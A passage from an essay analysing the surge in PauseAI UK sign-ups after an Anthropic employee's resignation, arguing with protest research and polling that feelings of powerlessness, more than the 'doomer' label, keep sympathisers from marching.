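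PauseAI UK was making the same argument as before, and people were still using the word "doomer". The label evidently can't stop a large number of people from joining when the news is alarming enough. Coxon was also well placed to answer the charge of irrationality, because he had worked at one of the companies and was reporting what his colleagues thought. People who had dismissed the campaigners as cranks now had to dismiss Anthropic's staff too, and some did. Foot notes that sceptics suspected a marketing ploy, and Miller called that suspicion "totally understandable".

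But the surge doesn't show that the label deters people less than it did. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who hear about PauseAI signs up. It would gain 1,000 supporters if a million people heard about it and 30,000 if 30 million did. Sign-ups would rise thirtyfold even if people were just as embarrassed by the label. PauseAI UK could look into this by comparing the share of its website visitors who signed up before and after Coxon's resignation, though the later visitors may also have been more worried when they arrived.

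Too much else happened at the same time to credit Coxon alone. Newspapers ran many stories about AI agents hacking companies, and Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September. Three days later Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told the Trades Union Congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing AI. When a senior minister says this, a voter who agrees with her is unlikely to seem eccentric.

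People can also sign up to a campaign without telling anyone, so sign-ups are a poor measure of stigma. Turnout at a march is a better measure because neighbours and employers may see who is there. PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street on 15 September, while people were still signing up, and marched there on 21 November with at most about 1,000 people. If "tens of thousands" of sign-ups means at least 20,000, at most one in twenty of the new supporters joined the November march.

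### Embarrassed, or unconvinced that it would help?

Stigma isn't needed to explain a loss of that size. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a Dutch town before and after a 1983 demonstration against nuclear missiles in The Hague. Of every 100 residents, about 74 sympathised with the cause. The campaign reached about 60 of them, 10 intended to go, and 4 went. Only about one sympathiser in eighteen took part, even though the cause was respectable. Churches and trade unions supported the Dutch peace movement, and roughly half a million people attended the demonstration.

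People can also support a movement while disliking its name. In a 2013 poll by HuffPost and YouGov, only 20% of Americans called themselves feminists, although 82% thought men and women should be social, political and economic equals. Less than four years later, millions joined the Women's March, and they didn't have to call themselves feminists to do so. People can likewise march with PauseAI without calling themselves doomers.

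Sherman thinks the main obstacle is that people feel powerless. He told Transformer that campaigners need to persuade people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad. Research on protest gives him some support. Believing that protest works predicts taking part about as well as anger does, and in Ostarek and colleagues' experiment, the argument that protest works was the only one that changed what people did. No comparable study shows that removing a stigma gets people to protest.

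The two obstacles may be hard to separate. The teacher who worries about the staff room might put up with the jokes if she thought the march would change a minister's mind, but a small chance of embarrassment would be enough to keep her at home if she expected the march to achieve nothing. An experiment could vary both obstacles. Some people would get a general appeal to join the movement, and others would get a specific task, such as asking their MP to support a named bill. Half of each group would also read that critics call the campaigners doomers. If the specific task raised participation much more than the insult lowered it, organisers could worry less about the label.

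The label probably matters more to people with a professional reputation to protect, and a pause campaign needs some of them as witnesses. A civil servant or AI researcher who fears being the only one to speak could sign a statement that stays secret until fifty of her colleagues have also signed, so that nobody could call her a doomer before she knew how many of them agreed with her.
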